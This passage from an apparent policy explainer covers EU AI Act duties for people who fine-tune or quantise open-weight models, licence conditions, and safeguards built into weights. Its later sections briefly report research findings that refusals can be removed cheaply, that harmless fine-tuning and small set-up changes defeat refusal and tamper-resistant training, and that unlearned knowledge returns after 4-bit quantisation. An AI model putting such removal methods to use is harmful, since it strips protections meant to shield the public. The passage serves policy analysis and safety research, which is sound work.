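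A modifier may not know how much compute it took to train the original model. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that the guidelines provide fixed thresholds for such cases. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission's term for the dangers of the most powerful models, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP. The fine-tune still used less than one 20,000th of that.

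The FAQ doesn't mention quantised copies. Rounding involves no training, and computing an importance matrix over a million tokens takes only about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Producing a plain Q4_K_M copy should therefore not make anyone a provider, but this is an inference from the threshold, and the Commission has not confirmed it.

The Commission uses computing power as a proxy for how much a modification changes a model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's summary, explains that a modifier becomes a provider if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute can be a poor measure of that difference, because removing a model's refusals takes very little compute and may change its risks a good deal. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models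 as New Models*, propose judging modified models by how their behaviour changes. The European Union's research centre published that study but hasn't adopted its approach as policy. A behavioural test would identify more of the altered models, but someone would have to run it on thousands of files, whereas anyone can estimate compute in a minute.

A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and its new training data. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The Commission can impose fines from August 2026. So far the AI Office, which supervises these models, has mainly held technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

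The router company is still responsible for its assistant even if it doesn't have the provider's duties. The guidelines cover only the AI Act, and data-protection and consumer law apply to a local assistant as they do to the rest of the company's business. The Act also has separate rules for finished AI systems, including one that people should know when they are talking to a machine. If the assistant gives a customer harmful advice or reveals someone's address, the company is the obvious party to hold responsible, because it chose the build and put it on its website. It would have little chance of blaming Meta or a volunteer who uploaded a GGUF file, because open-weight licences normally exclude any warranty.

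### What the licences require

Licences differ mainly in whether they restrict how people use the model. Epoch AI's table of models lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as unrestricted and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted, although anyone can download both.

The Llama 3.1 licence is one of the restrictive ones. It applies to fine-tuned and quantised versions as well as the original, and has four conditions that could affect the router company:

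- Its use must comply with Meta's acceptable use policy, which forbids a list of harmful and illegal purposes.
- If it offers customers a product or service that contains the model, it must display "Built with Llama" prominently.
- If it gives the model to anyone else, it must include the licence and Meta's copyright notice.
- If it distributes a fine-tuned version, the name must begin with "Llama", so "Router-8B" would break the licence and "Llama-Router-8B" would not.

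Companies with more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need separate permission.

Many Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss use the Apache 2.0 licence. It allows almost any use, but anyone who passes on a modified copy has to include the licence, keep the existing notices and say which files have changed. DeepSeek has released several models under the MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice.

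A licence gives the developer grounds to sue, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the model file. Licences work well enough for companies that can be identified and located. The people responsible for open servers can be difficult to find, as SentinelLABS couldn't classify the networks of 16 to 19% of these servers.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Since a developer can't enforce anything after release, researchers have looked for protections that are part of the weights and hard to remove. In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged such techniques immature overall. It described filtering harmful topics out of a model's main training text as more robust than the others.

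In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and their other abilities didn't suffer noticeably. Their knowledge of it stayed low through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. That is over ten times as much training as defences added after training had withstood. The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information from its prompt or a search tool.

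Filtering facts out of the training data should also remain effective after 4-bit rounding, although this is an inference. A model that never learnt the facts has no earlier state for the rounding to restore, unlike the unlearned models whose knowledge returned at 4 bits.

Another approach, tamper-resistant training, repeatedly simulates attempts to train a safeguard away and adjusts the model's weights so that those attempts fail. The first results looked strong, but Qi and colleagues, who had earlier shown that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal, found that small changes to the fine-tuning set-up could defeat the protection.

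Neither approach would help the router company much. It can't filter data that Meta has already used, and filtering suits narrow subjects that ordinary users don't need. A support assistant has to understand passwords, firmware and wireless security, and much the same knowledge would help someone break into a neighbour's network. The company still depends on refusal and on the checks around the model to handle requests for that kind of help.

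Developers can also test for the worst case before they publish a model. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned a version to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version stayed below its own threshold for high risk. Such a test covers only the methods and tools available at the time, and OpenAI can't take the weights back if someone later finds a better method.
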